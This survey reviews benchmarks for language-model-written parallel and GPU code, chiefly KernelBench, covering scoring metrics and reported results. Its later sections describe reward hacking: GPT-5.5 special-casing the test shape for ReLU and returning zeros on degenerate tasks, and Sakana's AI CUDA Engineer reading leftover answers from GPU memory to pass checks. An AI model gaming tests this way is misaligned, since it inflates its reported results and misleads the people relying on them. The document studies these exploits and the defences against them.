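*Learning Reasoning World Models for Parallel Code* (Singh, Guha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parallel program that multiplies two lists of numbers element by element and adds up the products. The harness runs it on ten pairs of random lists and compares each result with a serial program's. The parallel program has the same race as Mattson's π program, because all threads add to one shared total without coordinating. Whether the race spoils a result depends on the exact timing of the threads, which the harness doesn't control.

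If a race condition makes one run in 20 fail, and the runs are independent, the program passes all ten tests about 60% of the time. With 100 tests, it would pass them all only 0.6% of the time. But a program with a race that makes one run in 10,000 fail would still pass all 100 tests 99% of the time, and the failures may become more frequent on a busier machine or with more threads.

Even without a race, whether a parallel program gives the correct result can depend on the number of processes. Suppose an MPI program divides 1,000 elements among its processes and rounds each share down to a whole number. With 8 processes, each handles 125 elements and the result is correct, but with 16, each handles 62 and no process handles the last 8 elements. ParEval's MPI runs use only process counts that are powers of two, so this error never appears if the array's length is also a power of two and at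 least as large as the number of processes.

Race detectors check how threads access memory, so they can find a race even when the program's output is correct. ThreadSanitizer, for example, monitors a program as it runs and reports when threads access the same location without synchronization and at least one of them writes to it. It only examines code that runs on the chosen inputs, and it slows the program down, so speed has to be measured separately.

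Singh and colleagues trained language models to predict ThreadSanitizer's findings from the source code alone. They tested the models on DataRaceBench, a set of about 200 OpenMP programs, some with deliberate data races. The best model correctly predicted whether a program had a race 75.2% of the time. Such a model can give quick feedback on unfinished code, but it is wrong about one time in four, which is too often for accepting or rejecting answers in a benchmark.

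Testing on a second machine can reveal further errors. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) reran device-independent answers on a machine with different processors, and between 1% and 7% failed there, depending on the language. Possible causes include races and differences in compilers and rounding.

The harness also has to tolerate the rounding differences that come from adding numbers in a different order. Rounding errors partly cancel, so their total typically grows with the square root of the number of terms. Budanaz and colleagues widen the tolerance accordingly. For a sum of a million 32-bit numbers, they allow an error of at least about 0.01% of the largest value in the expected output.

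### Translating whole programs

ParEval's tasks are single functions, but scientific programs span many files. *ParEval-Repo* (Davis, Khillan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can translate complete programs from one execution model to another. Its 16 tasks are drawn from six programs of 109 to 3,039 lines. Each task is a translation from CUDA to Kokkos, from CUDA to OpenMP's GPU directives, or from OpenMP code for CPUs to OpenMP code for GPUs. A translation counts as correct only if it passes the program's tests and runs on the GPU, a stricter check than ParEval's text search.

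Davis and colleagues scored each translation twice, using different build files (the files that tell the compiler how to assemble the program). The "code-only" score used build files the researchers had written, while the "overall" score, which was consistently much lower, used the model's own. They also reported build@1, the probability that a single attempt compiles.

ParEval-Repo measures how many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a correct translation is expected to take, but doesn't score the speed of the translated programs. It divides the average number of tokens per attempt by pass@1. If an attempt uses 10,000 tokens and one in four succeeds, a correct translation takes an expected 40,000 tokens.

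None of the models tested in 2025, which included o4-mini and Llama 3.3, correctly translated any program longer than 133 lines. *ParaCodex* (2026) reports better results with an agent that analyses a program before translating it and checks its work along the way. When given working build files, the agent succeeded in every trial on four of the programs. When it had to write its own build files, it still succeeded in 80% of trials on XSBench, which has 2,449 lines.

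XSBench was the only one of the six programs with public translations, so the agent's model may have seen a solution during training. The agent succeeded in only 40% of trials on a 127-line program when it had to write the build files, so length was not the only difficulty.

### Speeding up existing programs

*HPC-Bench* (Cui, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tests a more common programming task, speeding up the slowest part of a working program. It uses 114 workloads from established collections of scientific and other demanding programs. In each one, a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time, is used to find the computation that takes the most time. The model rewrites only that part. The harness then puts the new code back into the original program, checks the program's output and times the rewritten part.

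For 92 of the workloads, models could either improve the serial code or parallelise it with OpenMP. The other 22 were existing CUDA programs. Cui and colleagues removed any OpenMP directives from the originals so that every CPU program started out serial. Since the originals are public, models may have seen the removed directives during training.

HPC-Bench has two main scores, both of which count wrong answers as a speedup of 0. Fast@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct and reaches a required speedup. Speedup@k is the expected best speedup among k answers, with the best counted as 0 if none reaches the required speedup. A Speedup@k below 1 doesn't mean that using the model would slow programs down, because a programmer without a useful rewrite would keep the original program, which corresponds to a speedup of 1.

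The researchers generated ten answers per task with each of three models from 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder. The ranges below run from the worst to the best model.

| Setting | Correct answers, all models | Fast@3: at least as fast as the original | Fast@3: at least 1.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 76.9% | 0.67–0.72 | 0.10–0.17 |
| OpenMP, 16 threads | 61.4% | 0.27–0.36 | 0.15–0.25 |
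| CUDA | 38.8% | 0.45–0.54 | 0.09–0.11 |

OpenMP answers were correct more often than CUDA answers, but the models were less likely to produce an OpenMP answer that ran at least as fast as the original. Many of the programs ran too briefly to benefit from parallel code. Of the 61 programs with the simplest code, 41 didn't reach a speedup of 1.05 with 16 threads on medium-sized inputs. Half of these 61 originally took less than about 7.3 milliseconds, and one took only 11 microseconds, so starting and coordinating the threads could take longer than the work. The low OpenMP scores therefore partly reflect the choice of input sizes.

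A few programs also strongly affected the average speedup. When the required speedup rose from 1 to 1.5, GPT-5.1's chance of success on OpenMP tasks fell by about a third, but its Speedup@3 fell only from 2.72 to 2.60. Most of that average came from programs with very large gains, such as a matrix multiplication that ran 49.6 times as fast, which is more than 16 threads alone would normally provide. The original loops used memory poorly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the serial version 4.3 times as fast by reorganising them. ParEval's hand-optimised baselines leave much less room for such gains.

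### Separating the model from its tools

Many programmers now use agents, which can run code, read the results and revise their work. An agent's score depends on its model, but also on the software that runs it, the tools it can use and any written instructions, known as skills. HPCAgent-Bench measures the effect of each by changing one and keeping the others fixed. Its 722 tasks include loops that are difficult to optimise, 179 kernels related to scientific computing, and machine-learning models. (The paper uses "kernel" for any such computation, including those that run on ordinary processors.)

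The harness times each answer on several inputs that the agent hasn't seen. A difference from the baseline counts only if it is statistically significant at the 10% level; otherwise, the speedup is recorded as 1. Random variation is therefore less likely to raise a score, as it could in Mercury. The inputs also change between timed runs. In an experiment with fixed inputs, Budanaz and colleagues found that one answer appeared to be 5,309 times as fast as the baseline because it had saved an earlier result. With new inputs, it was 20 times as fast.

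The speed score is a geometric mean, so a single 0 would reduce the whole score to 0. Failed tasks therefore receive no speed score, and the success rate is reported separately. Budanaz and colleagues compare two versions of an agent only on the tasks that both solved.

For programs that run on several processors, HPCAgent-Bench calculates efficiency as ParEval does, by dividing the speedup over a single-processor baseline by the number of processors. Comparing a program with its own single-processor version would reward slow code. For example, a program that takes 100 seconds on one processor and 12.5 seconds on eight would have a perfect efficiency of 1. Measured against a baseline that takes 10 seconds on one processor, the same program has an efficiency of 0.1. HPCAgent-Bench also measures weak scaling, which is whether a program can handle a proportionally larger problem in the same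 time when it runs on more processors.

The experiments used Qwen3.8-27B, Kimi-K2.7 and OSS-120B, three models with downloadable weights. Their code ran up to 5.0 times as fast as code from compilers that parallelise programs automatically. An earlier version of the paper, by Budanaz and colleagues, covered 689 tasks and reported a maximum of 4.2 times. On 16 GPUs, 8 of Qwen's 11 answers ran faster than PyTorch's own distributed version, while the other two models reached only 0.2 to 0.5 times its speed.

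Budanaz and colleagues made 48 comparisons in which they changed one part of the agent. Only 6 showed a significant change in speed, and 9 showed a significant change in token use. Advice about the programming language made little difference to speed, with an average ratio of 1.05. Feedback mattered more, as agents that couldn't time their code before submitting it wrote programs 0.88 times as fast as those of agents with unlimited timing and submissions, though they used fewer tokens.

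Few of the 48 comparisons showed a significant difference, but the other changes may still have affected speed. In 5 comparisons, the data ruled out a change in speed of more than a factor of 1.2 in either direction. Another 37 were inconclusive, mainly because agents' results vary so much between runs. In 20 identical attempts at one task, Qwen's speedups ranged from 0.51 to 100. With one attempt at each of 40 tasks, the smallest change in speed that the experiments could reliably detect was a factor of about 1.3 to 2.

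## KernelBench and the scoring of GPU kernels

KernelBench tests kernels for neural networks, whereas ParEval and its successors mostly test scientific code. PyTorch already implements each operation in KernelBench, often with very fast code that experts have tuned for years. A model has to beat that code, and often its best chance is to combine operations that PyTorch runs separately.

### The task format

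Each task is a short PyTorch program with a class named Model. The class has one function that sets up the network's parameters and another, forward, that does the computation. Two helper functions supply the inputs. The language model must write a class named ModelNew that computes the same result with custom kernels in place of some or all of the PyTorch operations. The original prompt specifies CUDA and includes one worked example, the addition of two vectors, but the format also allows Triton and other languages.

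One KernelBench task multiplies a 256-by-131,072 matrix by a 131,072-by-256 matrix. In a sample answer from Ouyang and colleagues, the kernel uses one thread for each of the 65,536 numbers in the output, and each thread does 131,072 multiplications and adds up the products. ModelNew compiles this kernel and calls it where Model called PyTorch's multiplication function. An expert would probably also split each sum among several threads.

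KernelBench fixes the shapes of the inputs and changes only their values between tests. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to test whether models could produce specialised kernels with little effort, since these are often faster than general ones. *KernelBench-Verified* describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for a network layer with exactly 64 channels. The code used a loop of fixed length, so the compiler could remove the loop's overhead and keep intermediate values in the GPU's fastest memory. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. It would give wrong results with more than 64 channels, but KernelBench counts it as correct.

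The model also decides which operations to replace. If it rewrites one small step of a large network, leaves the rest to PyTorch and makes the whole network 1% faster, its code still counts as faster than the baseline. The tasks cover only the forward computation, so they don't test the kernels that calculate gradients during training.

### Three levels

Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as matrix multiplications, convolutions and loss functions. PyTorch passes many of these to closed-source NVIDIA libraries that are very hard to beat. Other tasks leave more room for speedups. One task computes GELU, a common activation function, with a formula that PyTorch runs as seven separate kernels. GPT-5.5 fused them into a single kernel that was 8.5 times as fast.

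Level 2 has 100 sequences of operations, such as a convolution followed by ReLU and the addition of a bias. It mainly tests fusion. For each task, a script randomly picked one demanding operation and two to five simpler ones to follow it, and a language model turned the list into PyTorch code. The researchers then checked the tasks by hand.

Level 3 has 50 full architectures, including AlexNet (an early image-recognition network) and MiniGPT (a small language model). The model being tested also has to work out which parts of a longer program are worth rewriting. Ouyang and colleagues added a fourth level of 20 harder tasks based on the Hugging Face model library, but published no results for it. They also left users to divide the tasks into training and test sets.

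KernelBench doesn't supply reference kernels. Ouyang and colleagues expected people to run it on many kinds of hardware, including chips that didn't exist yet, and the best kernel for one chip may be a poor choice for another. FlashAttention-2, a kernel for the attention step in language models, lost 47% of its hardware utilisation when run on NVIDIA's H100 instead of the older A100. Many of the tasks also had no handwritten kernel. PyTorch runs on all these platforms, so KernelBench uses its output as the correct answer and its running time as the baseline.

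As a result, the scale has no natural upper end, whereas Mercury's ends at the fastest human solution. A large KernelBench speedup may only mean that the PyTorch program was wasteful. One Level 1 task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which contains only zeros outside its diagonal. The PyTorch version builds the whole diagonal matrix and does a full multiplication. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's kernel multiplied each row of the other matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry and ran 13 times as fast.

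### fast_p and the averages

In their original blog post, Ouyang and colleagues reported percentiles of speedup among the correct kernels. Percentiles like these can't rank a model that writes a few very fast kernels against one that writes many slow ones. For the paper, the researchers defined a score that combines correctness and speed:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

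N is the number of tasks, and the term inside the sum is 1 if the kernel for task i is correct and has a speedup above p, and 0 otherwise. So fast_0 is the share of tasks with a correct kernel, and fast_1 is the share with a kernel that is correct and faster than the baseline. A threshold below 1 can also be useful, because even half the speed of an expert's kernel may be an achievement.

Suppose a model writes kernels for five tasks. One kernel is wrong, and the other four have speedups of 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 3.0. The table shows how common summary scores change if the fastest kernel has a speedup of 30 instead of 3, or if the slowest kernel is also wrong.

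| Summary | Original results | Best speedup is 30 | Slowest kernel is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast_0 | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| fast_1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Median, correct kernels | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Geometric mean, correct kernels | 1.10 | 1.96 | 1.44 |
| Arithmetic mean, correct kernels | 1.4 | 8.1 | 1.7 |

fast_1 hides the size of every gain and loss. A speedup of 1.01 counts as much as one of 30, and a speedup of 0.99 counts as little as a wrong answer. Reporting several thresholds helps, since fast_10 would rise from 0 to 20% when the best speedup became 30. Ouyang and colleagues plot fast_p over a range of thresholds, which shows the whole distribution.

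The arithmetic mean is well above the typical result when a few speedups are very large, as in the ParEVO results. Here the speedup of 30 contributes 92% of the total. The arithmetic mean also gives gains more weight than losses. If one kernel doubles the speed and another halves it, the arithmetic mean of their speedups is 1.25, while the geometric mean is 1.

One extreme result still shifts the geometric mean, though less so in a large benchmark. Making one kernel ten times faster multiplies the mean of four kernels by 1.78, but the mean of 100 kernels by only 1.02. The median barely responds to extreme results, but it would also miss a real improvement on the hardest tasks.

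Another weakness of averaging over only the correct kernels is that the average can rise when the model does worse. In the last column of the table, the slowest kernel fails and the geometric mean rises from 1.10 to 1.44. *KernelBench-Verified* reports the same effect. When the researchers made the permitted output error ten times smaller, GPT-5.5's share of correct Level 1 kernels fell from 99% to 83%, but its geometric mean rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The kernels that now failed were mostly slower than PyTorch.

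The geometric mean has the advantage that changing the baseline doesn't change the order of two models that solve the same tasks, because it multiplies both models' means by the same factor. Under fast_1, their order can change. Suppose one model has a speedup of 1.1 on every task, and another has 0.9 on half of them and 5 on the rest. Their fast_1 scores are 100% and 50%. If the baseline becomes 1.2 times as fast on every task, the scores become 0% and 50%.

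### Results from February 2025

Ouyang and colleagues first tested seven models, since superseded, on an NVIDIA L40S GPU, with one attempt per task and PyTorch eager as the main baseline. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall and beat the baseline on 49 of the 250 tasks, just under 20%. The table gives the scores of three of the models.

| Model | Level 1: fast_0 | Level 1: fast_1 | Level 2: fast_0 | Level 2: fast_1 | Level 3: fast_0 | Level 3: fast_1 |
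|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 12% | 62% | 36% | 8% | 2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 55% | 10% | 56% | 24% | 56% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 6% | 6% | 4% | 30% | 8% |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct kernels about equally often on Levels 1 and 2, but 58% of its correct kernels on Level 2 ran faster than PyTorch, compared with 18% on Level 1. Fusion probably explains much of the difference, because Level 2 offers more opportunities for it. On Level 1, o1's kernel for a standard matrix multiplication took 3.39 milliseconds, while PyTorch took 0.397, a speedup of 0.12.

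Ouyang and colleagues separated kernels that failed to run from kernels that ran but gave wrong output. Failures to run included compiler errors, illegal memory accesses and crashes, while wrong output meant incorrect values or an array of the wrong shape. The two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, failed on fewer than 55% of tasks, and the other models failed on more than 70%. Almost all of this difference came from failures to run. Among kernels that ran, every model had similar trouble producing correct output.

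In a separate sample of 100 generated kernels, 27 failed to compile or crashed, 23 produced wrong output and 50 were correct. The researchers suggest that models were trained on too little CUDA code, which makes up only 0.073% of The Stack, a large public collection of code.

The score also depended on the prompt and the GPU. With three examples of optimised kernels added to the prompt, o1 tried more ambitious techniques and made more errors, and its fast_1 on Level 2 fell from 24% to 16%. The same DeepSeek-R1 kernels for Level 2 scored 36% on the L40S and 47% on an A10G. Repeated attempts and feedback also raised scores considerably.

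On Level 1, torch.compile was easier to beat than eager mode, even though it is supposed to make programs faster. DeepSeek-R1's fast_1 was 12% against eager mode and 38% against torch.compile. Ouyang and colleagues traced this to a small fixed overhead each time a compiled program runs, which matters because many of the tasks take only a few microseconds.

### What version 0.1 changed

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged dozens of tasks in Levels 1 and 2 that had finished in microseconds on an H100, because launch time could make up most of the measurement. The ReLU task, for example, originally took 13 microseconds. If 5 of these were launch time, a kernel that did the remaining work twice as fast would take 9 microseconds, for a measured speedup of about 1.4 instead of 2.

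The new version aims for 1 to 15 milliseconds per task in Levels 1 and 2, which also meant shrinking the slowest tasks.

| Task | Original time | Time in v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.013 ms | 6.97 ms |
| Sum of an array | 0.0148 ms | 5.41 ms |
| Batch of matrix multiplications | 0.104 ms | 8.47 ms |
| Square matrix multiplication | 0.347 ms | 3.81 ms |

Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. Larger inputs reduce the gain from saving a kernel launch, and they can make main memory the limit on a task whose data previously fit in the GPU's cache.

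The lab also repaired tasks that didn't test much. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had removed 43 tasks from its own study of KernelBench for reasons such as outputs that hardly varied or were too close to zero for the check to detect errors. The lab kept tasks that reflected normal use and fixed most of the others. In some Level 2 tasks, the random choice of operations had produced sequences that cancelled themselves out. One task averaged each set of numbers into a single number and then applied softmax, which scales a set of numbers so that they add up to 1, so the answer was always 1. In Level 3, some recurrent networks had carried hidden information from one run to the next, and the new versions take it as an explicit input.

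Version 0.1 also added an option to test kernels with more varied random inputs, but it is off by default. The lab recommends comparing each result with the GPU's physical limits. For example, an H100 needs at least 0.14 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers, so a shorter measured time means something is wrong.

In 2026, *KernelBench-Verified* found that three faulty tasks remained in Level 2, each with a correct output that is always zero. In one, an operation replaces every positive number with zero, and the next replaces every negative number with zero. For all three, GPT-5.5 wrote code that returned zeros without doing the computation, which gave speedups of 34, 71 and 235. The researchers excluded the tasks. Including them would have raised GPT-5.5's geometric mean on Level 2 from 0.85 to about 0.98, but its fast_1 only from 64.9% to 66%.

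### Scores in 2026

In May 2026, *KernelBench-Verified* tested seven models on all three levels, using the standard prompt and asking for CUDA kernels. Each model wrote five answers per task without feedback, and the paper kept the fastest correct one. It timed the kernels on an H200 GPU against PyTorch eager with TF32 switched on, a faster baseline than the usual one, and checked their outputs on extra inputs that the models hadn't seen.

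| Model | fast_0 | fast_1 | Geometric mean, correct kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 53.0% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 51.4% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 42.9% | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 42.1% | 0.60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 40.9% | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 40.5% | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 39.7% | 0.61 |

The choice of summary changes the ranking. Gemini 3 Flash ranks third on fast_1 and sixth on the geometric mean, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks last and third. Gemini's kernels beat PyTorch slightly more often than Claude's, but many of its other kernels were very slow, especially on Level 1, where its geometric mean was 0.28. Someone who could fall back on PyTorch whenever a kernel was slower would care little about those losses, so fast_1 and the size of the gains would be more useful to them than the geometric mean.

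GPT-5.5 wrote correct kernels for almost every task but beat PyTorch on only about half. Its fast_1 was 52% on single operations, 64.9% on sequences and 32% on full architectures. Its geometric mean speedup was 1.43 under the standard protocol and fell to 0.88 with the faster baseline and extra inputs. The scores leave out memory use, and 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch.

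Much smaller models with special training are also close to the limit on correctness. *KernelZero* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote a correct CUDA kernel for 75.8% of Level 1 tasks in one attempt, and for all of them within ten. As a result, fast_0 no longer separates good models well when they get several attempts.

Two other studies scored GPT-5.6 on single operations. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* covers 56 of the first 60 Level 1 tasks, with kernels written in Triton using 16-bit numbers. The baseline was the fastest of eager mode, torch.compile and a set of earlier torch.compile timings. GPT-5.6's kernels beat it on 22 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.235 on those 22. *EdgeKernelBench* (2026) uses a similar set of tasks in three levels, with input sizes suited to small devices, and compares kernels with code from TVM, a compiler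 for machine-learning models.

The table compares the Level 1 results of these studies with the best one from 2025.

| Study | Model | Attempts | GPU | Baseline | fast_0 | fast_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | L40S | eager | 67% | 12% |
| *KernelBench-Verified* | GPT-5.5 | best of 5 | H200 | eager with TF32 | 99.0% | 52.0% |
| *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* | GPT-5.6 | 1 | A100 | fastest of three | 91.1% | 39.3% |
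| *EdgeKernelBench* | GPT-5.6-sol | 1 | Jetson AGX Orin | TVM | 79.6% | 51.0% |

Models have clearly improved since 2025, but the table can't show by how much. GPT-5.5's score is higher because it had five attempts where DeepSeek-R1 had one, but lower because it was measured against a faster baseline. The figures also don't show that GPT-5.6 writes slower kernels than GPT-5.5, because the tasks, number format, GPU and baseline all differ.

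The gap between studies is even wider on operation sequences. GPT-5.6-sol's fast_1 was 13.7% in *EdgeKernelBench*, while GPT-5.5 reached 64.9% on KernelBench's Level 2. One likely reason is that TVM can fuse operations itself, so a model gains less by fusing them.

Even the programming language can determine whether a model scores above zero. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* tested the same model in CUDA and then in Triton, changing nothing else. The share of correct kernels was 0% in CUDA and 10.7% in Triton. Most of the CUDA answers failed to compile because of mistakes in the C++ code that connects a kernel to PyTorch, so the CUDA score was a poor measure of the model's ability to write the kernels themselves.

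## How outputs are checked and how wrong kernels pass

KernelBench counts a kernel as correct if its output matches PyTorch's on a few random inputs. The best models now pass this check on almost every task, so the wrong kernels that pass it matter more.

The harness first draws random inputs, using a function that comes with each task. It then builds the PyTorch reference and the generated version from the same random seed, which gives both the same weights, and runs them on the inputs. Finally, it compares the outputs element by element with a PyTorch function called torch.allclose. If y is an element of the reference output and ŷ is the matching element of the kernel's output, every pair must satisfy

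$$|y - \hat{y}| \le \tau + \tau\,|\hat{y}|$$

Here τ is the tolerance, which Ouyang and colleagues originally set to 0.01. The current harness uses 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones. Wrong kernels have got through at each of these steps.

### Inputs that leave nothing to do

KernelBench's ReLU task uses a matrix of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers, all drawn from between 0 and 1. ReLU only changes negative numbers, so it leaves this input unchanged. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe how GPT-5.5 exploited this. Its code returns the input unchanged if it has exactly the shape given in the task, and runs a proper ReLU kernel for any other shape. The code passed the standard check with a 374-fold speedup.

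The prompt includes the function that generates the inputs, so the model had access to their shape and range. Zhang and colleagues call the shortcut deliberate. The code alone can't prove intent, but the shape test has no use outside the benchmark.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends calculating the hardware's limits, which would have exposed this kernel. The matrix occupies 6.4 gigabytes, and an H100 needs about 3.8 milliseconds to read it and write it back. The lab measured PyTorch's ReLU at 6.97 milliseconds, so a real kernel could be at most 1.8 times as fast. But this calculation only catches extreme results. It would miss a shortcut that raises a speedup from 0.9 to 1.3, because that gain would look like good engineering.

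Zhang and colleagues added a hidden test suite that runs each kernel on four versions of the inputs.

| Input values | Errors the test is meant to expose |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Same as the standard check |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow, and rounding errors that grow with the numbers |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Underflow, and division by very small numbers |
| Multiplied by −1 | Shortcuts that assume positive inputs |

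A kernel has to pass all four tests, but the harness times it only on the original inputs. Zeros and integers stay unchanged, so a triangular matrix remains triangular. GPT-5.5's ReLU fails the last test because it returns negative numbers where the correct answer is zero.

In 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the standard check but failed the hidden tests. Of these tasks, 26 were in Level 1, where a single operation is easiest to skip. The negated inputs caught the most failures. On Level 1, applying the hidden tests alone lowered GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup from 1.37 to 1.17.

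Some of the failures were ordinary bugs. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which loses accuracy when the two are nearly equal. Its error was below 0.0001 on the usual inputs but reached 0.236 on inputs three times as large.

The hidden tests change the input values but keep the shapes. Zhang and colleagues argue that writing a kernel for one shape, like the earlier one for exactly 64 channels, is a legitimate optimisation, but relying on all inputs being positive is not. Tests that changed the shape would also have missed the ReLU shortcut, because the code falls back on its proper kernel for other shapes.

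### An audit of the fast kernels that passed

To look for remaining shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues collected 453 kernels from five of the models. All had passed the hidden tests and were faster than PyTorch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each read every kernel's code, the PyTorch reference and the measured speedup, and judged whether the kernel was a legitimate optimisation.

| Verdict | Kernels |
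|---|---|
| Flagged by both models | 6 |
| Flagged only by GPT-5.5 | 34 |
| Flagged only by Claude | 8 |
| Flagged by neither | 405 |

The researchers then reviewed the six kernels that both models had flagged. They accepted two as legitimate uses of a fixed shape and classed the other four, 0.9% of the total, as hacks.

That figure probably undercounts the wrong kernels. According to Zhang and colleagues, the eight that only Claude flagged contain incorrect algebraic simplifications whose outputs happened to stay within the tolerance. Adding them gives 12 kernels, or 2.6%. Most of the 34 that only GPT-5.5 flagged differ from PyTorch in edge cases, such as inputs containing NaN, the marker for an undefined number.

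One of the four hacks, by Kimi K2.6, contains a mistake that the task's output doesn't reveal. The task is to calculate a loss for each element of a 32,768-by-32,768 matrix and return the average. The kernel matches the matrix with a list of targets along the wrong axis, so it gets individual losses wrong. But the predictions and targets are random and independent, so the average over a billion elements is almost the same as the correct one. The kernel passed all four tests with a speedup of 8.3.

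Another of the four is less clearly invalid. The task is to compute the running product of each row, and GPT-5.5's kernel stops once the product is exactly zero and leaves the rest of the row as zeros. With inputs between 0 and 1, the product becomes too small to represent after about 150 of the 32,768 elements, so the kernel skips nearly all the work. Its output is still correct unless infinities or NaNs appear later in the row, because zero times any finite number is zero. The test inputs therefore mainly affect its speed. If the product never reached zero, the kernel would have to process the whole row, and its speedup of 4.3 would probably disappear.

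Zhang and colleagues also had models rewrite the four kernels without seeing the test inputs or the configuration in the prompt, and the original shortcuts no longer worked. Withholding this information for every task would also keep models from knowing which shape to optimise for.

### Answers left in memory

The next step, running the reference, can leave the correct answer where the generated kernel can get it. When a program releases GPU memory, PyTorch keeps it for later requests and doesn't clear it. If the harness has released the reference's output, a kernel that allocates an array of the same size and does nothing else may receive the same memory, with the correct answer still in it, and pass with a very short runtime. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists this among the common forms of reward hacking it has seen. A harness can prevent it by running the generated kernel first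 or by overwriting the memory before the kernel starts.

Leftover data can also hide an ordinary failure. Wafer, a startup that works on model-written kernels, describes a kernel that tried to use more of the GPU's fast memory than was available. On an older version of AMD's software, the kernel failed silently and read whatever was stored at the address it reached. Wafer now compares the outputs of repeated runs and rejects a kernel if they differ in any bit. This test doesn't depend on the tolerance, but it can reject correct kernels that add numbers in a different order each time.

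The best-known case of leftover answers is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It used several language models to translate PyTorch code into CUDA and then produce many variants. It kept the variants that passed the check, timed them, and showed some of the fastest to the models as examples for the next round. Like reinforcement learning, this process favours any kernel that is fast and passes the check, even if the kernel is wrong.

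Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that their system at least matched PyTorch's speed on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks. The company behind the system also advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations. According to the report's limitations section, the system found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases", and a Twitter user, @main_horse, helped identify the problem. The headline results appear unchanged in the same report.

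The company's public statement went further, saying that the exploit had worked "in a number of cases" and that the system could also find new exploits in the benchmark's tasks. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes the statement in an update dated 24 February, after outside testers had failed to confirm the speedups. Sakana apologised, said it had made its harness more robust, and promised to revise the paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the gain was closer to 10% to 100% (speedups of 1.1 to 2 times) in preliminary results, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

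In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues published a new paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, and Sakana's original announcement page now shows its abstract. Their updated system averaged a speedup of 3.13 on the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2, but 1.49 after they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated.

They excluded a task if

- all its outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01,
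- its outputs hardly varied between random seeds,
- its outputs were nearly uniform along an axis,
- changing the input hardly affected the output, or
- a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged the PyTorch code to be inefficient or redundant.

Most of the 88 tasks on their lists are there because of the last criterion. A kernel that beats inefficient code can be correct, so the drop from 3.13 to 1.49 doesn't measure how many kernels were wrong.

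Both of the paper's detailed examples of "cheating" give the right output. One kernel does the diagonal-matrix task described earlier without building the full diagonal matrix, for a speedup of 51. The other kernel's task applies softmax to a single number, which always gives 1, so the convolution before that step has no effect on the result. The kernel uses the constant 1 for that step, for a speedup of 124. Neither speedup is much evidence of skill in writing kernels. The tasks need repair, because a stricter comparison of outputs would still accept both kernels.

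The new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests kernels with several sets of initial weights and several input shapes. It also covers gradient calculations, which KernelBench leaves out. When Lange and colleagues ran their optimised kernels on new shapes, those for layer normalisation and for a linear layer with ReLU lost some of their advantage, while the one for a block of the ResNet image-recognition network kept it. Zhang and colleagues' reasoning implies that such specialisation is not a fault, but it matters a great deal to someone whose inputs change size between requests.

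### Outputs smaller than the tolerance

Even with good inputs and clean memory, the comparison can accept a useless answer. The outputs of softmax add up to 1, so longer rows have smaller outputs. If all the inputs are equal, each output is 1 divided by the length of the row. Suppose a kernel returns only zeros and the tolerance is 0.01. The second term of the limit is proportional to the kernel's output, so it is zero and the allowed error is 0.01. The kernel therefore passes on any row of more than 100 equal inputs.

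| Length of row | Correct value of each element | Error if the kernel returns 0 | Allowed error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 | fails |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | passes |
| 393,216 | 0.0000025 | 0.0000025 | 0.01 | passes |

The zeros are 100% wrong in every row of the table, but the check measures the error against a fixed number.

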